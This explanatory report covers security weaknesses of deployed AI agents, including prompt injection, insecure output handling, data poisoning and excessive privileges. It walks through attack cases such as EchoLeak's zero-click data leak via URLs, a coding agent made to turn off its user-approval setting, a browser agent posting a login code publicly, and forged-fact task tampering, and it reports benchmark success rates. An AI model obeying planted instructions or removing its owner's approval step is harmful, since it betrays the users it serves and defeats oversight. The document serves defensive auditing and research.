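# Prompt injection, insecure output handling, data poisoning and excessive privileges in deployed AI agents

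## What is a deployed AI agent, and where can it be attacked?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting the model call tools and act on the results. On its own, a language model takes in text and writes more text. Tools are functions that the model can call to read email, query a database or make a payment, which lets it carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. A deployed agent is one that an organisation has put to work on real data and accounts. The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The Forum's working description is a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. This covers chat assistants that run code and agents that browse the web or write software.

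The same features that make AI agents useful also expose them to attack. Agents read material that strangers wrote, produce text that other programs act on, depend on data that others supplied, and hold working credentials. Security specialists call the corresponding weaknesses prompt injection, insecure output handling, data poisoning and excessive privileges.

### One invoice through the loop

An AI agent that processes supplier invoices for a medium-sized company might read them from an email inbox, check them against a database and schedule the payments.

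| Part | What the invoice agent has |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The developer's instructions, requests from the accounts clerk, suppliers' emails and their attachments |
| Tools | Read the inbox, send a reply, query the supplier database, schedule a payment |
| Stored data | Supplier records with bank details and purchase orders; a searchable collection of contracts and payment rules; the agent's own notes on earlier invoices |
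| Credentials | A mailbox login, a database account, a token for the bank's payment system |
| Outputs | Database queries, payment orders, emails to suppliers, a daily summary on an internal web page |

Suppose a furniture supplier emails an invoice for €4,200. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads at one step. At the start, the context holds the developer's instructions (match every invoice to a purchase order, pay approved suppliers only) and the clerk's request to deal with the morning's email. The model then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. Here, the call is to fetch the unread email.

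The model only writes the call. The harness runs the matching function under the company's login and adds the result to the context, in this case the supplier's email and the text of its attachment. Then it runs the model again on the longer text. The model writes a query for the purchase order, and the harness runs it and adds the record to the context. The amounts match, so the model's next call schedules a payment of €4,200 for the end of the month. When the bank's confirmation comes back, the model writes a line for the daily summary and finishes, since it has no more calls to make.

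By that point, the developer's rules, the clerk's request, a stranger's email and a confidential database record are all in one stretch of text, and the model has chosen each step based on everything in it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, describes the same process, in which an agent calls the model repeatedly and uses earlier output to direct later calls. One bad passage near the beginning can therefore affect every later step.

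The loop also separates deciding from acting. The model proposes a payment, but the harness and tools make it, with whatever permissions the company has granted. The Frontier Model Forum says this separation matters in practice because models and harnesses fail in ways that are hard to predict, whereas engineers can put fixed, conventional limits on tools and the environment they run in, and those limits can determine how far the damage spreads.

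### What there is to lose

Integrity means the process does what it should. The invoice agent loses integrity if it pays a forged invoice for chairs nobody ordered. Confidentiality means data stays with those entitled to it. The agent would breach confidentiality by telling the furniture supplier what a competitor charges. Control means the owner decides what the process does and can stop it.

Control can fail while integrity and confidentiality hold. For example, text in one supplier's attachment could lead the agent to pay that supplier's invoices weeks before everyone else's. Each invoice is genuine, each amount is right and no data has leaked, yet an outsider now sets the company's payment schedule. Security frameworks more often pair integrity and confidentiality with availability than with control, as OWASP does when it describes the harm an agent can cause when it has more capabilities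 than it needs. Availability matters too, but it can't replace control, because an agent can be fully available while following an outsider's instructions.

### Where the four weaknesses sit on the loop

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that makes its model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it to the model (direct injection) or put it in a document, web page or tool result that the agent picks up while working (indirect injection). Only the accounts staff can type to the invoice agent, so a direct attack would need an insider or a stolen login. Anyone who knows the company's invoicing address can attempt an indirect attack.

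At the other end of the loop, the agent passes the model's text to other software, such as a database, browser or mail server. Insecure output handling means passing that text on without the checks that untrusted input needs. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares this to giving users indirect access to the other system, because a prompt can control what a model generates. With the invoice agent, the "user" may be a stranger, because the wording of an invoice can shape the query sent to the database.

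In data poisoning, the attacker plants false or malicious data in the model's training material, or in something the agent later looks up or remembers. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers three stages: pre-training on general text, fine-tuning for a particular task, and embedding, which converts text into the numerical form that many search systems use. Poisoning may bias the model or give it a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. After training, an attacker can also poison the invoice agent's memory or its retrieval store, the searchable collection of contracts and rules from which the software copies passages into the context. A false note that a supplier has changed banks could sit in memory for months before the next invoice arrives. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on such a premise long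 after its source has gone.

Prompt injection and data poisoning can overlap. If an agent reads a malicious email and saves part of it to memory, the injection becomes data poisoning, and the attacker doesn't need to send another email.

An agent has excessive privileges when it has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. OWASP treats this as part of a broader problem, excessive agency, and traces it to three causes. Excessive functionality means that the agent's tools can do more than it needs, as when an extension installed to read documents can also alter and delete them. Excessive permissions arise when a tool meant for reading connects to the database through an account that can also write. Excessive autonomy means that the agent can take a high-impact step, such as a large payment, without anyone's approval. All three affect how much harm other failures can do,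 though none gives an attacker a way in. Those failures include plain mistakes, and OWASP lists a model's own fabrications among the common triggers.

Output handling and privilege problems are easy to confuse because both appear when a tool does something harmful. If the database runs a malformed query because nobody checked it, the problem is output handling. If the same query can erase the supplier records because the agent's account has permission to erase them, the company also has a privilege problem, which needs a separate fix.

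### How they combine

An unknown sender submits an invoice with instructions hidden in the attachment. The agent follows them and looks up every supplier's bank details. It can do this because its database account can read the whole table, although the task only needs one record at a time. The agent then writes the details into the daily summary as part of an external URL. The page that displays the summary fetches such URLs automatically, and the request sends the bank details to the attacker's server.

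The injection by itself changed only what the model wrote. If the agent had not had broad database access, the attacker would have learned the details of only one supplier. Without automatic fetching, no data would have left the organization, and the clerk would just have seen a strange summary.

An attack can also end with a tool that is allowed to send data out, rather than with an unchecked output. OWASP describes an assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail through an extension that can also send messages. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP gives three separate ways to stop this attack: an extension that can only read, a login limited to reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. All three limit what the agent can do, and none requires the model to recognise the malicious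 email. The Frontier Model Forum similarly observes that an injection with limited effect in a tightly confined agent could lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes in one with wide access to files and stored credentials.

### The OWASP lists

Auditors commonly take their categories from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation best known for its top ten of web application risks. Its GenAI Security Project maintains two lists that are relevant to agents. On August 3, 2026, OWASP (2026) published the current top ten for applications built on large language models. Hundreds of specialists contributed, and the ranking is based mostly on practitioners' votes, with some weight given to recorded incidents. The top ten for agentic applications came out in December 2025, although its title says 2026. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers and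 practitioners contributed to that list, and its review board included representatives of the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

The two lists differ in the role the model plays. According to the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the first covers a model used as a component inside an application, and the second covers a model that takes actions, with tools to invoke, memory between sessions and consequences downstream. Both lists apply to the invoice agent. Matched by definition, the four weaknesses correspond to the lists as follows.

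| Weakness | Language-model list, 2026 | Agentic list, December 2025 | Changed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | ASI01 was also "Agent Behavior Hijack" |
| Insecure output handling | LLM10 Improper Output Handling | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution (in part) | LLM10 was once "Insecure Output Handling" |
| Data poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning; LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning; ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (in part) | LLM05 was once "Training Data Poisoning"; ASI06 was also "Memory & Context Injection" |
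| Excessive privileges | LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation; ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | None |

The agentic list fits output handling least well. It has an entry for output that runs as code, but none that squarely covers a web page leaking data because it treats a model's text as safe. An auditor who worked from that list alone could miss the final step in the invoice chain. OWASP's prompt injection category also covers more than attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises the entry as including a legitimate user's input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

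The number in each OWASP code is a rank, and OWASP reassigns it with each edition. LLM03 was training data poisoning in the first list, supply chain risks in the 2025 edition, and is now excessive agency. LLM05 meant improper output handling until August 2026 and now means data and model poisoning, so an audit finding that cites "LLM05" without a year could lead a reader to check the wrong end of the loop. The agentic codes have a similar but smaller problem. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives the final names, but draft names remain in other OWASP material, including the December announcement and slides from the following month.

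Several entries in both lists fall outside the four weaknesses. Sensitive information disclosure, second on the language-model list, covers any loss of confidentiality, whatever its cause. Unbounded consumption concerns runaway costs. On the agentic list, ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, is closely relevant to the invoice agent. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, illustrates it with an assistant that declares a supplier payment safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry has influenced the verification, and the reassured finance operator approves a fraudulent payment. An auditor tracing where the agent's output goes should therefore include the clerk who reads it, as well as the database and the bank.

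## Why does an agent obey instructions hidden in what it reads?

A language model reads everything in its context as one sequence of text. Nothing in that sequence forces the model to treat some parts as commands and the rest as information, so text written by a stranger can steer the agent just as its owner's instructions can. Developers label the parts and train models to respect the labels, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

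### One sequence with labels in it

A model receives its whole context as a single string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the string and repeats, whether it is writing a sentence or a payment order.

Special markers divide the string into roles by showing where the developer's instructions, the user's request and a tool's result each begin. In April 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the developer above the user and both above third-party text. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes such a ranking as a preference rather than a partition. The model has learned to favour some roles, but no mechanism stops it from following text in a low-ranking role instead.

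Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal activity of four models to find out why models obey low-ranking text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Since the wording was the same in every role, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers. The researchers then marked messages that real people had written to chatbots as tool results. The probes still gave an average probability of 76–88% that these were user text and no more than 20% that they were tool output, so sounding like a user affected how these models represented a message's role more than the label did.

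The researchers then tested whether this confusion correlates with obedience. They put the same command, to send a private file to an outside server, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the words around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text and 70% of the time when the probe rated it most like user text. The surrounding words could also have affected compliance in other ways, so the result supports the explanation without proving it. The models were also moderate in size, at 20 to 120 billion parameters.

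An instruction's position in the sequence independently affects whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless but incompatible instructions, such as two different styles for naming data fields. They kept the wording fixed and moved the instructions between the system message (where developers put their rules), the user's message, a tool result and a saved note. When two instructions shared one message, the models followed the first in 72–95% of the replies that followed either. That advantage shrank and often reversed when the instructions were in separate messages.

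Laddha and colleagues found that putting the operator's policy in the system message gave it surprisingly little protection. When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model they tested, from the Chinese company Alibaba, usually followed the later lines. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly kept to the policy when they acted. But in tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model followed the policy less often from the system message than when the same words came first in a labelled user message. The study covered conflicts over formats and file locations, with no attacker involved, and didn't test the leading commercial models, but its results are still a reason not to rely on the system message as the invoice agent's safeguard. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of replies to conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged, so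 the clerk would usually see a summary that didn't mention it.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Security engineers have seen a similar problem in software that sends commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the company's old accounts software has a form for looking up suppliers, and it pastes whatever someone types there into an SQL command. A person who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and the database will run the altered version. Attackers have used this to copy or change entire databases.

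Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database treats the name only as a value to look up, whatever characters it contains, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising a malicious name.

Simon Willison, a software developer, had this parallel in mind when he proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), he hoped for a similar fix, in which a model would accept instructions and data through separate slots. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a version of GPT-3 with separate slots, and that text in the data slot could still take over the model. Separate slots in the interface help little if the model doesn't keep their contents apart. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the fix looked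 extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, argues against comparing the two attacks. Its author, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database engine processes instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can highlight the data, train the model to give it less weight or scan it for attacks, but these measures try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

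The NCSC post suggests a different comparison, with what security specialists call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. A supplier can't order a payment from the company's bank account, but it can write to the invoice agent, which can. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". That leaves organisations to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do, and to keep models out of jobs where they couldn't tolerate the remaining risk.

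This argument is about guarantees, so it would hold even if a model resisted nearly every attempt, since an attacker may need only one success. It applies to current models. Ye and colleagues leave open whether new designs or training could keep roles cleanly apart inside a model. Until someone shows that they can, an auditor should treat the invoice agent's ability to ignore a supplier's instructions as a tendency to measure rather than a guarantee.

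### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The earliest public examples were direct injections. According to Rijo, the security company Preamble had privately reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that a line in a passage GPT-3 was asked to translate could make it drop the translation and write something else. Days later, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. People immediately began to redirect the bot, and one got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

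Those people were typing to the bot themselves, and they mostly embarrassed its owner. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra et al., 2023) showed that an attacker doesn't need any contact with the application. Applications had begun to fetch web pages and other outside material for their models, so an attacker could leave instructions in that material and wait for an application to fetch it. The researchers demonstrated this on their own test applications and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They called the attack indirect prompt injection and used ideas from computer security to classify its possible consequences.

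Indirect injection makes the user the victim. The agent is working for an honest employee and has that employee's access, whereas in a direct attack the user is the attacker and the developer can limit what that user may do.

People often confuse both kinds with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its maker trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a weapon. Jailbreaking requires only a person and a model. Willison (2024) objected to calling it prompt injection, which by his definition requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definition.

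The difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking matters in practice. Scheduling a payment is the invoice agent's ordinary work, so an injection that asks for one doesn't have to overcome any safety training. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still pay a forged invoice. Yet Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard lists, OWASP's 2025 list and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A product sold as "prompt injection protection" may cover jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection or some mixture, so the buyer has to ask which.

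### Where the text gets in

Email is the easiest route into the invoice agent. Anthropic, which makes the browser agent Claude for Chrome, gives the example of a user who asks for draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, contains white text on a white background. The user can't see the text, but the agent reads it as an instruction to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies. Attackers don't always need to hide the text, since an agent often reads a message before any person does.

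Files carry the same risk. The NCSC's example is a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate. Web pages are harder to vet because one page can have many authors. A shop owns its product page, but customers write the reviews, sellers write the listings and advertisers supply the ads. An agent that trusts the site's address also trusts what all of them write there.

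Images can also carry instructions. Rijo reports that the browser company Brave showed that instructions inside a screenshot could reach an agent that had never read the page's text. Some images influence an agent without any words, so a filter that looks for suspicious sentences would not detect them. In StakeBench, a June 2026 test of shopping agents that Rijo also describes, researchers changed a product's picture but not its description, ratings or page layout. The share of the time that agents chose the product rose from 10% to 77%.

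Coding agents read repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project's code and history. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public attack competition, describes 15 coding scenarios in which malicious text sat in places such as comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes. Outside contributors can often write in these places. Programmers also use some of them to give agents legitimate instructions, so an agent can't simply ignore what it finds there.

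The competition's 18 tool scenarios placed attacks in tool results, in fields such as "message" or "review". A tool can deliver an attack even when it works correctly. The invoice agent's supplier database belongs to the company, but if suppliers can update their own contact details through a web form, people outside the company write part of each record. To find every entry point, an auditor has to ask who wrote each piece of text, as well as which system supplied it. Tool descriptions and the agent's own saved notes can also carry attacks, and a later section covers the separate problems they raise.

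### Replacing the task and altering its result

Most tests of prompt injection use attacks that replace the task. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a page that contains an instruction to send a password file to the attacker. That instruction has little to do with the request, which makes it easier for the model or a filter to detect. An attacker may do better by keeping the task and changing one detail of the outcome.

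*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) calls this task tampering. In one of its simulated cases, an online marketplace asks its agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains false text that supports $1,074.99. If the attack works, the agent still settles the dispute, using the right tool and refunding the right customer, but it pays $175 too much.

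The Amazon researchers define indirect injection as outside content, however it is worded, that is meant to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. This includes false statements as well as commands, but not every lie. If the marketplace had only asked why the buyer wanted a refund, a false claim of damage would be misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer. By the same test, a supplier that bills the invoice agent's company for eleven chairs after delivering ten is committing ordinary fraud, but a supplier that claims on its invoice that company policy waives purchase orders for urgent deliveries is attempting an injection, because it has no authority to state company policy.

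Zhang and colleagues wrote attacks that misled the agent about different things to produce the same harmful result, and tested them on five models in 90 cases. The table gives the average share of attacked runs in which the harmful result occurred, without a defence and with a filter that detects and removes suspected injections.

| What the planted text targets | In the refund case | No defence | With filter |
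|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | A direct request for the higher refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | An invented policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A warning that a lower refund will cause a payment dispute | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | A claim that the system can't process a lower amount | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | A claim that the recorded amount leaves out an allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
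| The current facts | A claim that the higher amount is the authorised total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter worked well against direct requests but poorly against false facts, which look like the ordinary contents of a dispute file. Restricting the agent's tools also did little, because its job included paying refunds. The researchers chose tasks that would lead the agent to the decision under attack, so these figures probably understate how well a model would do if the attacker had to guess the task. But each request also named the source that should settle the matter, which real users seldom do, so the figures may overstate how well a model would do in practice.

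Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, found a similar gap in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They tested what they call near-target injection, in which the planted text is still an instruction but asks for something close to the right answer. In one banking task, where a user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50, one planted instruction moves the payment date by a day and another raises the amount to 51. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, the researchers tried three attacks at each point where the agent read planted text. At least one attack unrelated to the user's task succeeded at 1.5–5.9% of those points, depending on the model, compared with 7.5–32.4% for attacks aimed at a nearby error and 2.8–12.8% for those aimed at a nearby harmful action. The comparison isn't exact, because a near-target attack counted as successful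 once the agent made the altered call, whereas an unrelated one had to change the simulated environment. The gap also appeared in language tasks without tools, such as answering questions from a document.

For the invoice agent, tampering is mainly a failure of integrity, and it is harder to spot than a replaced task. The clerk would notice if the agent stopped paying invoices and started emailing the supplier list to a stranger. But a payment of €4,380 instead of €4,200, with a plausible reason in the summary, could go unnoticed for months. A company that tests its agent only with blatant hijackings may therefore overestimate its security.

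Tampering also raises a doubt about the whole approach of separating instructions from data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) considers an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent's problem is knowing whether the approval is real, rather than spotting a hidden command. A defence that stops the agent from acting on anything in the email will also make it ignore genuine approvals.

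Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting, which depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it may pass. They apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. Many injections supply a false answer to one of these questions. For instance, a forged quotation from the user gives the wrong sender, and an invented approval gives the wrong terms.

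They argue informally from this that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. For any action that the agent would take in the right circumstances, an attacker can falsely claim that those circumstances hold. An agent that has only the claim can't tell whether it is true, so it must either let attackers through or block honest people. To test current detectors, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, and one of them claimed an authority that the user might not have granted. Two detectors from Meta were about as accurate as guessing at telling the paired emails apart. The test was demanding because the detectors saw only the emails and not the user's instructions, but many companies would use them this way.

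The argument holds only when the agent has nothing but the description to go on, and a company can often change that. The invoice agent doesn't have to judge whether an email about an approval is truthful if approvals are stored in a system that suppliers can't write to and the payment tool checks that system itself. This works for facts that the company records, but not for appeals to judgement, such as an email warning that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today. Where no trustworthy record exists, the agent has only the message itself to go on.

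### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's own material and copying relevant passages into its context. UNU's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists email, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations among the sources it could draw on.

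Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could get into that context with a single email, even if the recipient clicked on nothing. When Copilot later drew on the email to answer a question, the attacker's text sat beside the organisation's confidential passages and could lead the model to put some of that information into a web address in its answer. The software displaying the answer then contacted the address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker's server.

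Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, that the attack chained several bypasses. It evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected prompts and got around a safeguard that removed links from answers. The attacker needed no account with the target organisation.

Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim Labs published on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers didn't have to install anything to get the fix, and there was no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, but it worked against a product in everyday use. The assurance that attackers took no customer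 data comes from Microsoft.

The attack breached confidentiality by letting the sender of an email control what Copilot did with an employee's access, and it didn't require changing any records. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, saw it as an extended version of leaks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Microsoft's patch closed one route, but it couldn't give the model the internal boundary that, according to the NCSC, current models lack.

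### A coding agent and two browser agents

Coding agents can do more damage than Copilot's office assistant because many of them run commands on a programmer's own computer. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a demonstration of an attack on GitHub Copilot, a separate coding assistant, using a vulnerability catalogued as CVE-2025-53773. The malicious text could be in a source file, a web page or other material that the agent read. GitHub Copilot could edit project files without asking, including a settings file that controlled the agent itself. An injection could make it turn off the requirement for the programmer's approval and then run commands freely.

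Microsoft fixed the flaw in its August security updates. Control failed first, because the agent removed the step at which its owner could have stopped it. Once the agent could run any command, the integrity and confidentiality of everything the programmer could access were also at risk. The invoice agent would have the same weakness if it could edit the file that sets its payment limit.

Browser agents act inside websites where the user is already logged in. That same month, Brave published a demonstration against Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent. Brave makes a competing browser, so it had a commercial interest in the result, but it described the test in detail. Its researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent went into the user's Perplexity account and Gmail, collected a one-time login code and posted it publicly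 on Reddit. Both confidentiality and control failed, and an attacker could have used the code to take over the account. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, and after publication Brave reported that a later one hadn't fully solved the problem either.

In July 2026, the company Manifold Security demonstrated another way to produce a similar effect, this time against Claude for Chrome. It found that any other extension in the user's browser could get Claude to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude's extension waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but didn't check that the click was real, so another extension could forge one. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

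Confidentiality and control failed here as they had with Comet, but an auditor should record a different cause. The extension accepted a forged click, and nobody hid an instruction in anything Claude read. Ordinary code can check whether a click is genuine, much as a parameterised query stops a database from treating a name as a command. No equivalent check exists for what happened with Comet, whose agent mistook a stranger's comment for a request from its user.

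## How often does prompt injection succeed against current models and their defences?

On one benchmark, about one in a thousand prompt injections succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. In a harder test of the same product, an automated attacker succeeded in 57% of its attempts. The two results are compatible because the second attacker had practised on the test's scenarios against earlier models, and an older, weaker model answered many of the requests in Fable's place. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker, the task and the number of tries.

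### Counting successful attacks

Suppose a tester picks 40 harmful goals for the invoice agent, such as paying a forged bill or leaking a bank record, and sends 200 malicious invoices for each, for a total of 8,000 attempts. The per-attempt success rate is the share of the 8,000 attempts that work. The per-scenario rate is the share of the 40 goals that the tester achieves at least once.

The same test can give very different numbers on these two measures. Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and 80 of the 8,000 attempts succeed. The per-attempt rate is 1%, but the per-scenario rate is 2.5% if all the successes are in one scenario and 100% if there are two in every scenario. The per-scenario rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker had, so a result from 200 attempts per scenario can't be compared directly with one from ten.

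Many benchmarks report a third measure, the success rate within k attempts, which is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k tries at a scenario. This measure suits the invoice agent because a fraudster can send more invoices at almost no cost and needs only one to be paid.

If an attacker makes k independent attempts, each with probability p of success, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

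In one set of published results, the formula overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed. AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 includes results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 0.4% of the time. For 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.996^15, or about 5.8%, but the observed figure was 4.8%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even 0.35%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.4%, would give 5.1%.

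The gap is wider for models that are easier to attack. The table also includes a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Opus 5, and two older results. One is from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The other, reported by VentureBeat, is for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface.

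| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (September) | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 (September) | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

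### Why attempts are not independent

The formula gives too high a figure mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, every attempt succeeds in one of ten scenarios and no attempt succeeds in the other nine. The average success rate is then 10% per attempt, from which the formula gives a 79% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The true figure stays at 10% because the first attempt already settles the outcome in each scenario.

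Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over scenarios with different values of p always gives a lower result than applying it to the average p, because the curve rises more and more slowly as p increases (Jensen's inequality). When p is tiny and k is small, the curve is almost a straight line and the error is slight, which is why the formula comes fairly close for Opus 5 but is far off for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts.

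The unevenness matters more to a company than the formula's error. An agent with a low average failure rate can still fail repeatedly on one kind of task, and the company may be using it for that task.

However, an attacker who learns from failure can exceed the formula's upper limit, because later attempts become more likely to succeed than the first. For example, if an agent rejects a forged invoice and explains why, the attacker can adapt the next one to that explanation. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the security firm Promptfoo in which the success rate rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack could run over several turns of conversation. Those attacks were jailbreaks, where the attacker sees every reply. Someone who plants text in an email often sees no reply, so indirect injection should give attackers less to learn from, though they can still learn from whether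 a payment arrives.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker can expect one success on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the recipients all run the same agent with the same settings, the email may well fail everywhere or work in many places at once.

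### The Gray Swan benchmark

The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark come from public contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gray Swan has held more contests since then and used them to build the benchmark. Several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also worked on it. The September 2026 version has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a graphical interface. In each, the attacker tries to make the agent take an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data, destroying files, compromising a system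 or making a payment the user didn't intend. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the contest entries and kept 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models. These attacks are therefore stronger than a typical entry, but nobody has tuned them to the model under test.

The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. A dash means that Anthropic's card for that version gives no figure.

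| Model | July version (28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks) | September version (37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | – |
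| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% | – |
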